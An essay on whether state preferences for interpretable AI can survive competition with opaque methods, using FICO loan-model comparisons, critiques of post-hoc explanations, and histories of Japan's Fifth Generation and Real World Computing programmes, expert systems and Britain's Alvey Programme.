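# Can a national preference for interpretable AI methods survive competition with opaque ones?

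## What the preference is and what survival would mean

A state has a national preference for interpretable AI when it consistently favors methods whose reasoning people can follow over methods whose workings they can't. States act on this preference through research funding, procurement and law. Japan did so in 1982, when its Fifth Generation project began funding computers designed around logic programming, and China has funded work on explainable AI since 2022. Meanwhile, most of the field has moved to methods that learn from data, and the most capable of these are among the hardest to interpret.

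### One loan, decided twice

Lenders often have to give reasons for their decisions, and researchers have tried many kinds of model on the same public loan records. In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose score is the main measure of consumer credit in the United States, ran a competition in explainable machine learning using about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit. Each record lists 23 facts about the applicant and whether they fell 90 days or more behind on payments within two years.

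McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, ran a search for small decision trees on these records and printed some of the results as rules. One of their lists, with the variable names put into words and the thresholds rounded to whole numbers, comes to this:

1. If the external risk estimate is 79 or more, predict repayment.
2. If the estimate is 71 to 78 and the last credit inquiry is at least a month old, predict repayment.
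3. If the estimate is 71 to 78, the inquiry field holds the code −8 or −9, and 74% or more of accounts carry a balance, predict repayment.
4. If the estimate is 71 to 78, the inquiry field holds zero or any negative code, 73% or fewer of accounts carry a balance, and the accounts are on average at least 64 months old, predict repayment.
5. Otherwise predict default.

The external risk estimate is itself a score that combines other risk markers, and a higher number means lower risk. The rules don't include how that score is calculated, so the list is readable only down to the score itself.

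An applicant might have an estimate of 74, no credit inquiries on record, balances on 60% of accounts, and accounts that average 48 months. None of the first four rules applies, and the lender refuses. Anyone can trace the refusal by hand. Rule 4 comes closest to applying, but the accounts don't meet its age condition.

A careful reader can also find what looks like a mistake. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists −7 as the dataset's code for "condition not met", for instance no inquiries. The search treated −7 as an ordinary negative number, so it grouped people with no inquiries with people who had sought credit within the past month. If this applicant had applied for a credit card two months earlier, rule 2 would have let the loan through. A loan officer would probably call that a bug, and could fix it by editing the rules.

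The same application could instead go to a neural network. Chen and colleagues trained networks of two, four and eight layers on these records. Such a network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results, passes the sums through a fixed curve, and repeats this layer by layer to produce an estimated probability of default. If that probability is high and the lender refuses again, the reader can check that the inputs were correct, that the arithmetic followed the weights, and how often the network has been right on past cases. The reader can also change an input and run the network again. Replacing −7 with 2 might lower the probability, but the network has no readable line that would prompt anyone to try it.

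The rule list and the networks differ little in accuracy. The rule list was correct on 71.9% of the applications in one test portion, and a longer tree with ten end points did no better, at 71.7%. The networks averaged between 67.4% and 73.1% over ten test portions, depending on their design and on how Chen and colleagues prepared the inputs. The comparison is rough because the data splits differ.

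The reader can check how the rule list reached its prediction, but that doesn't show whether the prediction was right about the applicant. The winning entry in FICO's competition, by researchers at IBM, had only two rules, and *TED* (2018), a paper on training models to give explanations, reports their thresholds. An applicant with 23 or more satisfactory accounts passes if their risk estimate is at least 70 and their revolving debt is at most 63% of their credit limit. That list is right about 72% of the time, and it would approve the applicant above, given 25 satisfactory accounts and modest card debt. Two lenders could therefore give the same person opposite answers, even if each explained its decision completely and truthfully.

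### The terms, and where they fail to pair off

An explicit reasoning system is a program whose knowledge and inference steps are rules or logic that a person can read. A statistical method estimates its behaviour from data rather than having it written by hand. An opaque model is one whose computation people cannot follow well enough to say why it gave an output. In an inherently interpretable model, the computation itself is the explanation. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer a practical test for inherent interpretability: the readable parts must be part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output.

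If a lender uses an opaque model and must give an applicant a reason for its decision, it has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the model produces its output. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) gives examples of two common forms. One identifies an input that influenced the decision, such as the applicant's low income. The other identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher.

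Either may be useful to Mr Smith, but he cannot check it against the model. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation which agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person who receives it does not know whether it is wrong in his case. Different explanation methods also contradict one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another. When the researchers showed practitioners such conflicts in a survey, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary habit, such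 as choosing a favourite method, or expressed uncertainty about what to do.

The distinction between "explicit" and "statistical" methods is different from the distinction between readable and opaque models. The loan rules are readable, but an algorithm estimated them from data, and McTavish and colleagues sped up its search with guesses from a large ensemble of trees, which is an opaque model. A small regression is also readable, though it is entirely statistical. FICO trains its own credit models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason, as Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

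Conversely, a hand-written base of 100,000 rules can be opaque as a whole even if each rule is legible, because no one can hold all the rules in mind or foresee which will act together. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. The rule base is at best decomposable. Lipton concludes that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise classifies very large rule systems as not simulatable but a single-unit network as simulatable.

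FICO's competition came close to measuring simulatability directly. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the judges gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%.

A model can be too large to understand even when all of its workings are visible. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) trained a loan-default model that consists of one equation, a product of all 42 input features raised to various powers. They had to cut it to about seven features before it could be put into a readable sentence.

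Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. Here, "opaque" describes only models that are too complicated to understand, since a government can end secrecy by ordering publication.

If a programme of hand-written rules lost to a method that learns from data, it may have lost because people wrote the rules by hand. In that case, the defeat shows little about readable models in general.

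### Three instruments

Research funding determines which methods get researchers, computers and students, but not what people do with the results. A state can pay for research on interpretable methods for a decade while its own ministries buy opaque ones.

Procurement determines which models public agencies use, and it can shape a whole market where the state is the main customer. But agencies can also choose opaque models that perform no better than interpretable ones. Many American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending that takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin compared it with a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences and found the two about equally accurate on data from one Florida county. The rule list was free, but as of 2018 this evidence had not slowed the courts' move towards proprietary models. Rudin's explanation is that there is no obvious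 way to make money from a model so simple.

A legal requirement applies to private firms, and it costs the treasury little because the firms and their customers bear the expense. Its effect depends on its wording. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Indian central bank's code requires lenders who reject a loan application to give the main reasons in writing. The code governs only the letter, so a lender might still use an opaque model and take the reasons from a post-hoc explanation. Rudin similarly reads European data-protection law as requiring an explanation but not an interpretable model.

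Rudin proposed a stricter rule for certain high-stakes decisions, under which no one may deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. This would have removed COMPAS. But the ban no longer applies once the opaque model performs better, which is when a preference for interpretable models comes under strain. A state that wants interpretable models even when they perform worse would need a law that still applies in that case.

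### Two motives

Some people prefer explicit methods because they believe these methods will perform better. Japan's Fifth Generation project rested largely on that belief. Rudin, Chen and colleagues defend a modern version of it in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). They hold that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that interpretability often improves accuracy because people can see what has gone wrong and fix it. Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, while reading the models and correcting the data brought significant gains.

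The loan records fit this view. An interpretable model by Chen and colleagues, which adds up ten small sub-scores, reached 73.8%, against 73.1% for the best neural network. That difference is much smaller than the variation between test portions. But the loan records are tables of meaningful facts, and simple models tend to do well on such data. For images, sound and text, Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently do better, though they think networks designed for interpretability can keep up. Gao and colleagues write that models built to be transparent typically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks, but that recent designs have begun to close the gap.

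The other reason is safety, which can justify the preference even if the readable method performs worse. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when a score on test data leaves out something that matters in use. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. A better test score does not prevent this kind of error, but a physician who can read the model might find and remove it.

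Interpretability gives people only a chance to catch a model's mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models left people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. The safety motive for preferring interpretable methods therefore depends on someone reading the model and understanding it well.

A long run of lost comparisons refutes the performance motive, because that motive is a forecast. A state that prefers interpretable models for safety still has its reason even if they lose every comparison. But its interpretability cost can change, meaning the performance lost, or the extra resources needed, because a model must be interpretable. As that cost grows, so does capability pressure, the incentive to drop a preferred method because a rival performs better. Arya and colleagues describe a mild case,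 in which a group from a major financial regulator asked them to help update its rules on explanation. The existing rules often kept lenders from using more accurate models that could help them avoid unnecessary risk.

Past programmes that expected to win on performance can show whether they lost because their methods were explicit. They offer only indirect evidence about whether a preference held for safety would also fail, by showing how large the pressure became and how institutions behaved under it.

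### Three tests of survival

A preference survives in name if official documents still state it. This is the easiest test to pass, because words like "explainable" can be applied loosely. Gao and colleagues describe language models that make predictions through human-readable concepts, with a side channel that lets other information bypass those concepts to maintain performance. They count these designs as interpretable, with some loss of fidelity. A ministry could fund models that send more and more information through the side channel without changing the wording of its programme.

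The test of money measures the share of the state's AI spending that goes to the preferred methods. The sum alone can mislead. Suppose a government spends 100 million a year on readable methods for a decade while its total AI budget rises from 200 million to 10 billion. It has cut nothing, but the share has fallen from 50% to 1%. A programme drifts when it keeps its stated preference while its money moves to the rival method. The test is of little use for a preference that works through law, because the state spends almost nothing on it.

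The test of use concerns which systems people rely on for the tasks the preference was meant to cover. It is the hardest of the three to pass and often the hardest to measure, because agencies and firms seldom publish what they run. It also requires a comparison with opaque alternatives. A bank that scores loans with a logistic regression may be obeying the law, or it may have found that nothing else predicts much better on credit records. Its choice is evidence that the preference has an effect only if an opaque model would have served the bank better and the bank still chose not to use it.

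## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1993

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent about 54 billion yen over eleven years on computers meant to reason in logic. In 1982 it set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to develop them, with Kazuhiro Fuchi as scientific director. ICOT built working machines and reached its speed target, but hardly anyone outside the project used the results, and many people later remembered it as a failure. Most of what went wrong had little to do with whether people could read the programs, although the failure can look like evidence against the explicit reasoning systems MITI had chosen.

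### Why MITI and Fuchi chose logic

Planning began in 1979. At MITI's request, the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, studied what kinds of computers would be needed in the 1990s. Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo chaired the main committee. Fuchi, who then ran the information sciences division of the Electrotechnical Laboratory, chaired the subcommittee on basic theory. Koichi Furukawa, another planner, later wrote an overview of the project, which Kahaner (1993) passed on to American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. By Furukawa's account, the planners held well over a hundred meetings and discussed five kinds of technology, including supercomputers for science and faster workstations, before settling on machines that draw inferences from stored knowledge.

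JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) lists the logic programming machine as only one of six machine designs for research. The others include a data-flow machine, which runs each operation as soon as its inputs arrive, and an improved version of the conventional von Neumann design, in which a processor works through its instructions in sequence. But the report's diagram of the planned system already shows a logic programming language at the boundary between hardware and software. By May 1982, the project had chosen logic programming for its core language, according to Kowalski (1982), one of the founders of logic programming.

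The planners thought logic would suit both the applications and the hardware. They expected future computers to work mainly with knowledge, and a rule in logic is a piece of knowledge that a machine can use directly. They also expected future computers to have many processors, and a logic program leaves much of the order of its steps open, so in principle the processors could share them. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, added that logic would make programmers of advanced software more productive and that it fitted human language. For example, a linguist's rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase translates almost word for word into a line of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. Prolog's built-in inference can then use such rules to analyse sentences, so nobody has to write a separate program to do it.

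Prestige mattered as well. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) quoted his prediction from ten years earlier that the project would refute the charge that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad. According to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), a critical history, researchers outside the United States had done most of the work on Prolog-style programs, so MITI hoped Japanese industry could use them to leapfrog the Americans. JIPDEC's planners likewise wrote that Japan should stop playing "catch-up".

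### Three lines of Prolog

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules. This one describes part of a power plant:

```
feeds(pump, boiler).
feeds(boiler, turbine).
affects(X, Z) :- feeds(X, Y), feeds(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts, stating that the pump feeds the boiler and the boiler feeds the turbine. The third is a rule, in which `:-` means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and each capital letter stands for anything. So X affects Z if X feeds some Y and that Y feeds Z.

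Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a fault in the pump can affect the turbine, and enters `affects(pump, turbine)`. Prolog proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a line that could establish the claim. Line 3 fits, with the pump as X and the turbine as Z.
2. It now has to show that the pump feeds some Y. Line 1 fits, with the boiler as Y.
3. It has to show that the boiler feeds the turbine. Line 2 states this.

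The answer is yes, and it follows entirely from lines 1, 2 and 3. If the answer is wrong, at least one of those lines is wrong about the plant, and the engineer can check them against the pipes.

Prolog can also use the same three lines to answer questions that nobody planned for. If the engineer asks what affects the turbine, Prolog finds the pump. If she asks for more answers, it goes back to the first condition and tries line 2, which makes the boiler X and the turbine Y. The second condition would now require the turbine to feed itself. That isn't in any of the lines, so Prolog stops without finding another answer. Going back like this is called backtracking. Prolog does it automatically, so the programmer can write down what is true without having to program the search.

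The rule covers only chains of two links, so it misses the boiler fault's effect on the turbine, as the engineer may notice. One more line would fix it. A person can find this mistake by reading the rule, as with the odd treatment of missing credit inquiries in the loan rules. Finding such mistakes gets harder as programs grow, and JIPDEC's planners wanted a question-answering system with at least 10,000 inference rules.

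### Safety in the 1981 plan

JIPDEC's planners worried about safety. They wrote that rulers must not be able to use computers to govern people, and that computers must not "turn against mankind". They concluded that the new machines should be "usable and likable". They also expected malfunctions to do more damage as computers spread. To prevent runaway computers, they proposed greater machine intelligence and devices to guard against malfunction. Neither measure requires that people be able to read the machine's reasoning, and many people who want interpretable AI today would consider greater machine intelligence part of the problem.

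The planners came closest to arguing for inspectability when they discussed the cost of software. They wanted very high-level languages that would make programs easy to check against a specification, and therefore more reliable. Explicit notation does help a programmer check a program before use, but someone who wants to know why the machine reached a particular conclusion needs something else. The chapters on why Japan needed the new computers never give the ability to trace a conclusion back to its grounds as a reason for using logic. One passage even says that, ideally, people should leave judgements involving logic to the computer, which would supply them with the data for important decisions.

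Fuchi's reasons in 1987 were likewise about inference, parallel hardware, language and productivity. ICOT's short statement, *Aim of the Project*, also presents logic programming as a way to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing.

Ringwood, an outsider to the project at Imperial College in London, did argue for the Fifth Generation on grounds of inspectability. *Metalogic machines* offered a "retrospective rationale" for the project, comparing logic machines with neural networks, which adjust their internal connections until their outputs are right. Once a neural network has learned something, its instructor no longer knows at the conceptual level what is going on inside it, and its basic responses cannot be justified. Ringwood regarded this as a serious defect, since much of AI is concerned with explaining why things are as they are. But Ringwood admitted to "a great deal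 of hindsight", and the paper is better evidence of what a sympathetic outsider thought than of what MITI intended.

MITI's preference was therefore based on a forecast that the methods would perform well and a wish to be original. When the computer manufacturers later lost enthusiasm for the project, the ministry had no separate safety argument for continuing it.

### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT started with Prolog and had to build most of its tools itself. Its first machine was a workstation called the personal sequential inference machine (PSI). It ran ESP, an extended version of Prolog, and ICOT's researchers wrote its entire operating system in ESP. The first model needed more than ten circuit boards for its processor and 16 for 80 megabytes of memory, while the second needed three for its processor and four for the same amount of memory.

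PSI drew one inference at a time, but the project aimed to build a machine with about a thousand processors. Furukawa describes Prolog's lack of concurrency (several activities going on at once) as a serious problem inherent in the language. Prolog tries its lines from top to bottom and its conditions from left to right. Different processors could try all the alternatives at the same time, but Ringwood points out that the number of activities then grows exponentially with the depth of the search, beyond the capacity of any practical machine.

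The operating system was another difficulty. An operating system runs continuously, responding to signals that arrive at unpredictable times from keyboards, disks and other programs. Backtracking is awkward here because a program cannot take back a message it has already sent to a printer.

ICOT's researchers studied two experimental languages that dealt with these problems, one by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory and the other by Ehud Shapiro. In 1985 Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). Each rule in GHC also has a guard, a test that must succeed before the rule can apply. When several rules match, the system may check their guards in parallel. It then commits to one rule whose guard has succeeded and discards the others for good. A restricted form of GHC became the basis of KL1 (Kernel Language 1), in which ICOT wrote the rest of its software. Furukawa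 called the invention of GHC the project's most important achievement.

The power plant example shows the drawback of this. Suppose the pump also feeds a cooler, and the engineer lists that fact first. Prolog tries the cooler, finds no link from there to the turbine, backs up, tries the boiler and returns yes. In a direct translation into GHC, the two facts become two rules whose guards don't distinguish between them, so the system may commit to the cooler. The next condition then fails, and so does the whole computation, even though there is a route through the boiler.

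The programmer can avoid this by writing instructions that collect everything the pump feeds and go through the list item by item. People can read these instructions too, but there are more of them, and many manage the search rather than describe pumps and boilers. A person can still trace a "yes" from GHC to the rules behind it, but a failure no longer shows that the rules contain no route to the conclusion, since a second run might succeed. Even in Prolog, someone who understood every line could be wrong about what the program would do, because, as Fuchi notes, certain natural ways of writing a grammar send it into an endless loop.

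In return, ICOT gained speed. Fuchi compared two programs for analysing English sentences on the same conventional computer. On one sentence with five possible readings, the Prolog version took 112.5 seconds and the GHC version took 1.75 seconds. On two other sentences, GHC was about 30 and 60 times faster. Not all of this was due to the language, since the Prolog program followed one analysis at a time while the GHC program carried the alternatives forward side by side.

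According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the word "kernel" in KL1's name reflected a wish to recover Prolog's search later, but KL1's basic character stayed the same until the project ended. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) accepted that KL1 was not a purely logical language but called it the best compromise available at the time. The project kept the name of logic programming but gave up part of what had made Prolog programs easy to read as statements about the world. ICOT did this because it wanted to run logic on parallel machines, not because of competition from an opaque method.

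The later hardware ran KL1. ICOT first connected several PSI workstations into a machine called Multi-PSI, then built the parallel inference machines, or PIMs. Their operating system, PIMOS, was about 133,000 lines of KL1. On top of PIMOS, ICOT's researchers wrote a database system, a language for representing knowledge and a theorem prover. They also tried out programs for circuit design, legal reasoning and genetic data.

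### The money and the speed

MITI paid for the whole project, and it had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. These are Furukawa's figures:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget, billion yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | about 8 |
| Intermediate | four years to 1988 | Small and medium subsystems | about 22 |
| Final | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | about 21 |
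| Extension | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 (estimate) |

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or 417 million dollars, and counts around 100 young engineers. Average annual spending rose from under 3 billion yen in the first stage to 7 billion in the third. For a decade, MITI funded the work it had announced.

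The speed target was between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, where one inference is a single step like those in the power plant example. JIPDEC's planners estimated that each step took 100 to 1,000 ordinary machine instructions, and that computers around 1980 performed 10,000 to 100,000 steps per second. The target therefore required at least a thousandfold increase. ICOT reached about 150 million inferences per second.

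That was remarkable engineering, but the unit measures only how fast a machine takes steps. If a problem offers ten choices at every step, a machine a thousand times faster can exhaustively search only three steps deeper in the same time. To solve harder problems, a program also needs somebody to supply knowledge about which choices to ignore.

### What the evaluators concluded

In June 1992 ICOT demonstrated its prototype at an international conference, and overseas researchers wrote evaluations for a workshop on the project. Most of these evaluations were favourable, which is not surprising, because Fuchi himself and his colleague Shunichi Uchida organised the workshop. *Preface* explains that they asked for presentations from foreign researchers who had worked with ICOT.

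Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, had shared Fuchi's vision of logic since they talked in Tokyo in 1979, and he told readers that they might regard his judgement as biased. He called the project an outstanding success. It had shown that a single logical language could serve for both machines and software, and the speed of some programs increased almost in proportion to the number of processors. He also believed that logic had made writing software orders of magnitude faster, based on how much ICOT had written in about two and a half years. No second team wrote the same programs in a conventional language for comparison, so this claim is an impression.

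Bibel thought an economist's standard was the wrong one for basic research. By that standard, he wrote, the project would count as a total failure, since its economic impact so far was probably close to zero. He expected the impact to come later.

Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, valued the project's planning most, because it had brought Japan's leading experts together and built a consensus among them. He accepted that some speech-processing forecasts had been too ambitious. He rejected the criticism that MITI should not have relied on logic alone, arguing that there was no other choice at the time because neural networks were "a good seven years away".

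In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) judged the project more harshly than Bibel did, though they hardly disagreed with him about the facts. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human specialists. He and Howard Shrobe found that the speed was within the planned range and that KL1 was an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines. But the applications were only demonstrations, and nobody had used them in practice. The Japanese computer manufacturers, who were members and owners of ICOT, had become disenchanted.

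The original plan had promised customers much more. JIPDEC's planners had described a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary that would get 90% of the work right and cost at most 30% as much as human translators, and a typewriter that would take dictation from a 10,000-word vocabulary. By 1987 Fuchi was writing that the project did not directly include machine translation, although its language research might contribute to it. Bibel felt that the project had met all its core targets and had dropped some less central ones for good reasons, though a manufacturer that had hoped to sell a translation machine might have considered translation central.

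### Why so few people used the results

ICOT's specialised hardware is part of the explanation. Ringwood explains that general-purpose machines sell in large numbers, so their makers can afford to improve them quickly, while specialised machines sell in small numbers and soon fall behind. The older AI language Lisp already ran faster on new general-purpose processors than on the ageing workstations that Xerox had built for such work. Bibel conceded that, at the time, ordinary machines might catch up with a specialised one before it was ready, though he still expected specialised machines to matter in the end.

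The hardware also kept potential users away. ICOT released its software free of charge in 1992, but large KL1 programs ran only on ICOT's own machines. A version for Unix, the system that many research computers used, was suitable only for learning the language. MITI therefore paid for two more years of work, in fiscal 1993 and 1994, to move KL1 onto Unix computers. A state that had built special machines for neural networks could have had the same problem.

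Feigenbaum and Shrobe put more weight on two other causes, the lack of applications that customers found effective and the reliance on Prolog, a language outside the mainstream. The manufacturers' alternative to Prolog was conventional software, which people also wrote by hand. A company that went back to its usual programming language was therefore avoiding the cost of retraining its programmers and rewriting its products, not choosing an opaque model over an interpretable one.

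The shortage of applications is partly related to explicitness, because someone has to write the rules that a system reasons from. In 1987 Fuchi listed acquiring large amounts of knowledge among the unsolved problems of advanced translation, and a sister project was compiling electronic dictionaries to help. JIPDEC's planners had already complained in 1981 that AI experiments took a lot of labour, since people had to prepare and enter the data and programs. A method that learns from examples can save some of that work.

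Expert systems built from hand-written rules were nevertheless selling elsewhere. The Stanford University News Service, reporting on a study of Japan by a panel that Feigenbaum chaired, described expert systems as the most successful commercial applications of AI research. In the introduction that Kahaner reproduced, Yuji Yamadori of JIPDEC wrote that Japanese firms were trying out expert systems, but that observers doubted AI could spread much further until there were established techniques for developing it. So the labour of writing rules probably limited what ICOT could demonstrate without making useful products impossible. Readable rules that a computer finds in data, like the loan rules, don't require that labour.

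The project's reputation as a failure may also reflect misunderstandings about its aims. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) says the project's announcement set off a worldwide race that lasted more than a decade. In a separate history, Garvey argues that foreigners misread the project, which was open, international and directed at public goods, with no plans for commercial products. American computer experts presented it as a threat to their country's dominance, and governments elsewhere responded with their own AI programmes. Later, people remembered it as a failure. Bibel made a similar point in 1992, blaming the bad press on exaggerated expectations and writing that the public had mistaken a broad vision in the first report for the project's final targets.

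This explains much of the reputation, but not all of it. JIPDEC's planners themselves wrote of meeting international competition and gaining bargaining power, and they set a price target for machine translation. The disenchanted manufacturers had supplied ICOT's staff, so they were not foreigners who had misunderstood the plan.

Nobody ran an experiment to separate these causes. ICOT did not test a logic program and a statistical one on the same task, and if Treleaven is right, neural networks were not yet a serious option when MITI made its choice. The project is therefore weak evidence on whether interpretable methods lose to opaque ones. It shows more clearly that a state can pay for a preferred method for a decade, meet its technical target and still end up without users.

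### Real World Computing

MITI's next programme, Real World Computing, moved towards opaque methods. It began in 1992, as the Fifth Generation project was ending. Treleaven, who had read the planning documents, wrote that if every mention of logic in the Fifth Generation plan were replaced with neural networks, the two plans would be almost identical.

That joke overstates the change. The programme text, published by the United Nations University, describes computers as already good at logical information processing, which is conscious, step-by-step and symbolic, but far behind people at "intuitive" processing, which is unconscious, parallel and learned from examples. The programme was to develop the intuitive kind and then combine the two. Logic-based computing remained on the list of key technologies, alongside neural, optical and massively parallel computing.

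The theory was nevertheless largely statistical. The key approach was expected to combine a probabilistic and statistical treatment of problems with learning and self-organisation, and to judge information by more flexible, quantitative measures than conventional systems, which dealt mainly in true and false. One of the four planning workshops was devoted to neural networks, according to the outline by the MITI official Kenji Torizuka in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1992). The other three covered theory and new functions, massively parallel machines, and optical technology. Torizuka left the budget to a committee, so his outline shows the direction of the research but not how much money each method received.

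MITI also changed how it would choose between methods. The Fifth Generation project had committed to logic near the start. Torizuka's outline instead called for rival approaches to compete in the first years and be narrowed down after an evaluation halfway through.

MITI made this turn on the basis of another forecast, that hand-written procedures would never cope with the noisy and incomplete information of everyday life. Neural networks had not beaten logic in a test, and the programme's planners called intuitive information processing "still immature". In the same issue, Yamadori wrote that neural computers might acquire knowledge and rules that people have difficulty acquiring. He was describing a way to avoid the labour that had held back rule-based systems, and he did not ask whether anyone would be able to read the result.

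The programme text lists three main technical requirements: openness, robustness and real-time response. In the text, "openness" means that a system can change or extend itself when it meets an unexpected situation, not that people can look into it.

The programme ran for its planned ten years. Computerworld's *Japan RWC project offers glimpses into IT future* counts 54 laboratories among the participants, from 16 Japanese companies, four foreign companies and one government institution. They showed about 100 results at the final exhibition in 2001, according to AIST Today (2001), the magazine of a Japanese government research institute. These included interfaces that combined gesture, facial expression and voice, robots that moved about and learned from the information they gathered, and hardware that reconfigured itself to suit the problem.

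## The programmes that answered Japan

After Japan announced its project in 1981, Britain, the United States and a group of American companies started their own computing programmes. In 1986 China included an "intelligent computer" in its high-technology plan. All of them funded explicit reasoning systems along with much else, and by the early 1990s most of that support had ended or moved elsewhere.

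These programmes copied one another, so they don't count as four independent trials, and any misjudgment by the planners in Tokyo was probably repeated elsewhere. Feigenbaum gave a keynote speech in Tokyo in 1981 praising the Japanese project. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat it posed. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book calling for a large American project in reply. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, wrote that Western researchers had quickly reoriented their work to match Japan's, and that Japan's record in cars and semiconductors made related work in the West seem legitimate.

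### How an expert system works

Feigenbaum had turned to expert systems, which apply specialists' rules, because he thought earlier researchers were wrong to look for general problem-solving methods.

*Strategic Computing* (1983), the programme plan of the American military research agency DARPA, includes a story that shows why such programs appealed to soldiers. In a then-recent war, one side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to follow any aircraft manoeuvre. The other side had the same radar and found a way to beat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four.

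Suppose an expert system had controlled that radar, with these (invented) rules:

1. If several echoes lie close together, treat them as a group.
2. If a group is approaching, make it the target.
3. If the target is a group, point the antenna at the middle of it.

The rules make up the system's knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, compares their conditions with the known facts, applies a rule whose conditions hold, adds its conclusion to the facts and repeats. Rule 1 classifies four echoes close together as a group, rule 2 classifies the group as a target, and rule 3 points the antenna at it. When the aircraft split up, no rule cancels the group, so the antenna points at the empty sky between them.

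An operator can ask the system to justify this. Each time the engine applies a rule, it records the rule and the facts that met its conditions, and it answers the operator by working back through the record. It pointed the antenna there under rule 3 because it had identified a target. It had identified the target under rule 2 because there was a group, and the group under rule 1 because four echoes had been close together. These are the steps the program took, so the answer matches the computation, which a post-hoc explanation may not. The operator can also see that no rule breaks up a group. The record doesn't include the reason for aiming at the middle, though whoever wrote rule 3 may have had a good one.

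DARPA complained that the real fix was logically simple, yet the forces in the field had no way to put it into the machine. Programmers at home had to write and test new software and send it out by air, which took several days even as a crash effort. With readable rules, the operator might have added a fourth on the spot:

4. If the members of a group are moving apart, make each one a separate target.

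### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

With Rule 4, the system would track decoys, which it was supposed to ignore, because an aircraft that drops a decoy produces two echoes moving apart. Someone who knows how decoys fall has to write another rule to distinguish them from aircraft.

Researchers call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. An engineer interviews a specialist, writes down rules and tests them on cases. The specialist looks at the wrong answers and thinks of conditions that nobody mentioned in the interview, often because good specialists don't know exactly how they reach their judgements. The engineer then revises the rules and tests them again. They must repeat this process for each new task and whenever a change in the world makes old rules false.

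The work also gets harder as the system grows, since a new rule can disrupt any of the existing ones. JIPDEC's planners had hoped for 10,000 rules, which form almost 50 million pairs. The rules in most pairs don't interact, but somebody has to find the pairs that do.

Learning from examples saves much of this labour, but it wouldn't have helped with the first attack by four aircraft, because there were no past examples of it. It helps most where examples are plentiful and experts struggle to put their knowledge into words.

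### Alvey

Britain's Alvey Programme began in 1983 with a budget of £350 million over five years. The government contributed around £200 million, according to Hansard (1984), the record of debates in Parliament, and refused to pay more than half the cost of any industrial work. Hansard (1983) records that the programme's central purpose was to make products and services that could compete in world markets, so its motive, like MITI's, was performance.

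*The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994) reports that microchips received 33% of Alvey's money and "intelligent knowledge based systems", or IKBS, received 13%. If that share applies to the whole budget, IKBS had about £45 million. Georghiou (2018), who helped to evaluate the programme, explains in *To every thing there is a season* that AI researchers invented the name IKBS to escape the bad reputation their field had had since a hostile review in 1973. IKBS included vision and speech as well as logic programming and rule-based systems, so 13% is probably too high an estimate for explicit reasoning, although other parts of Alvey also did some work of this kind.

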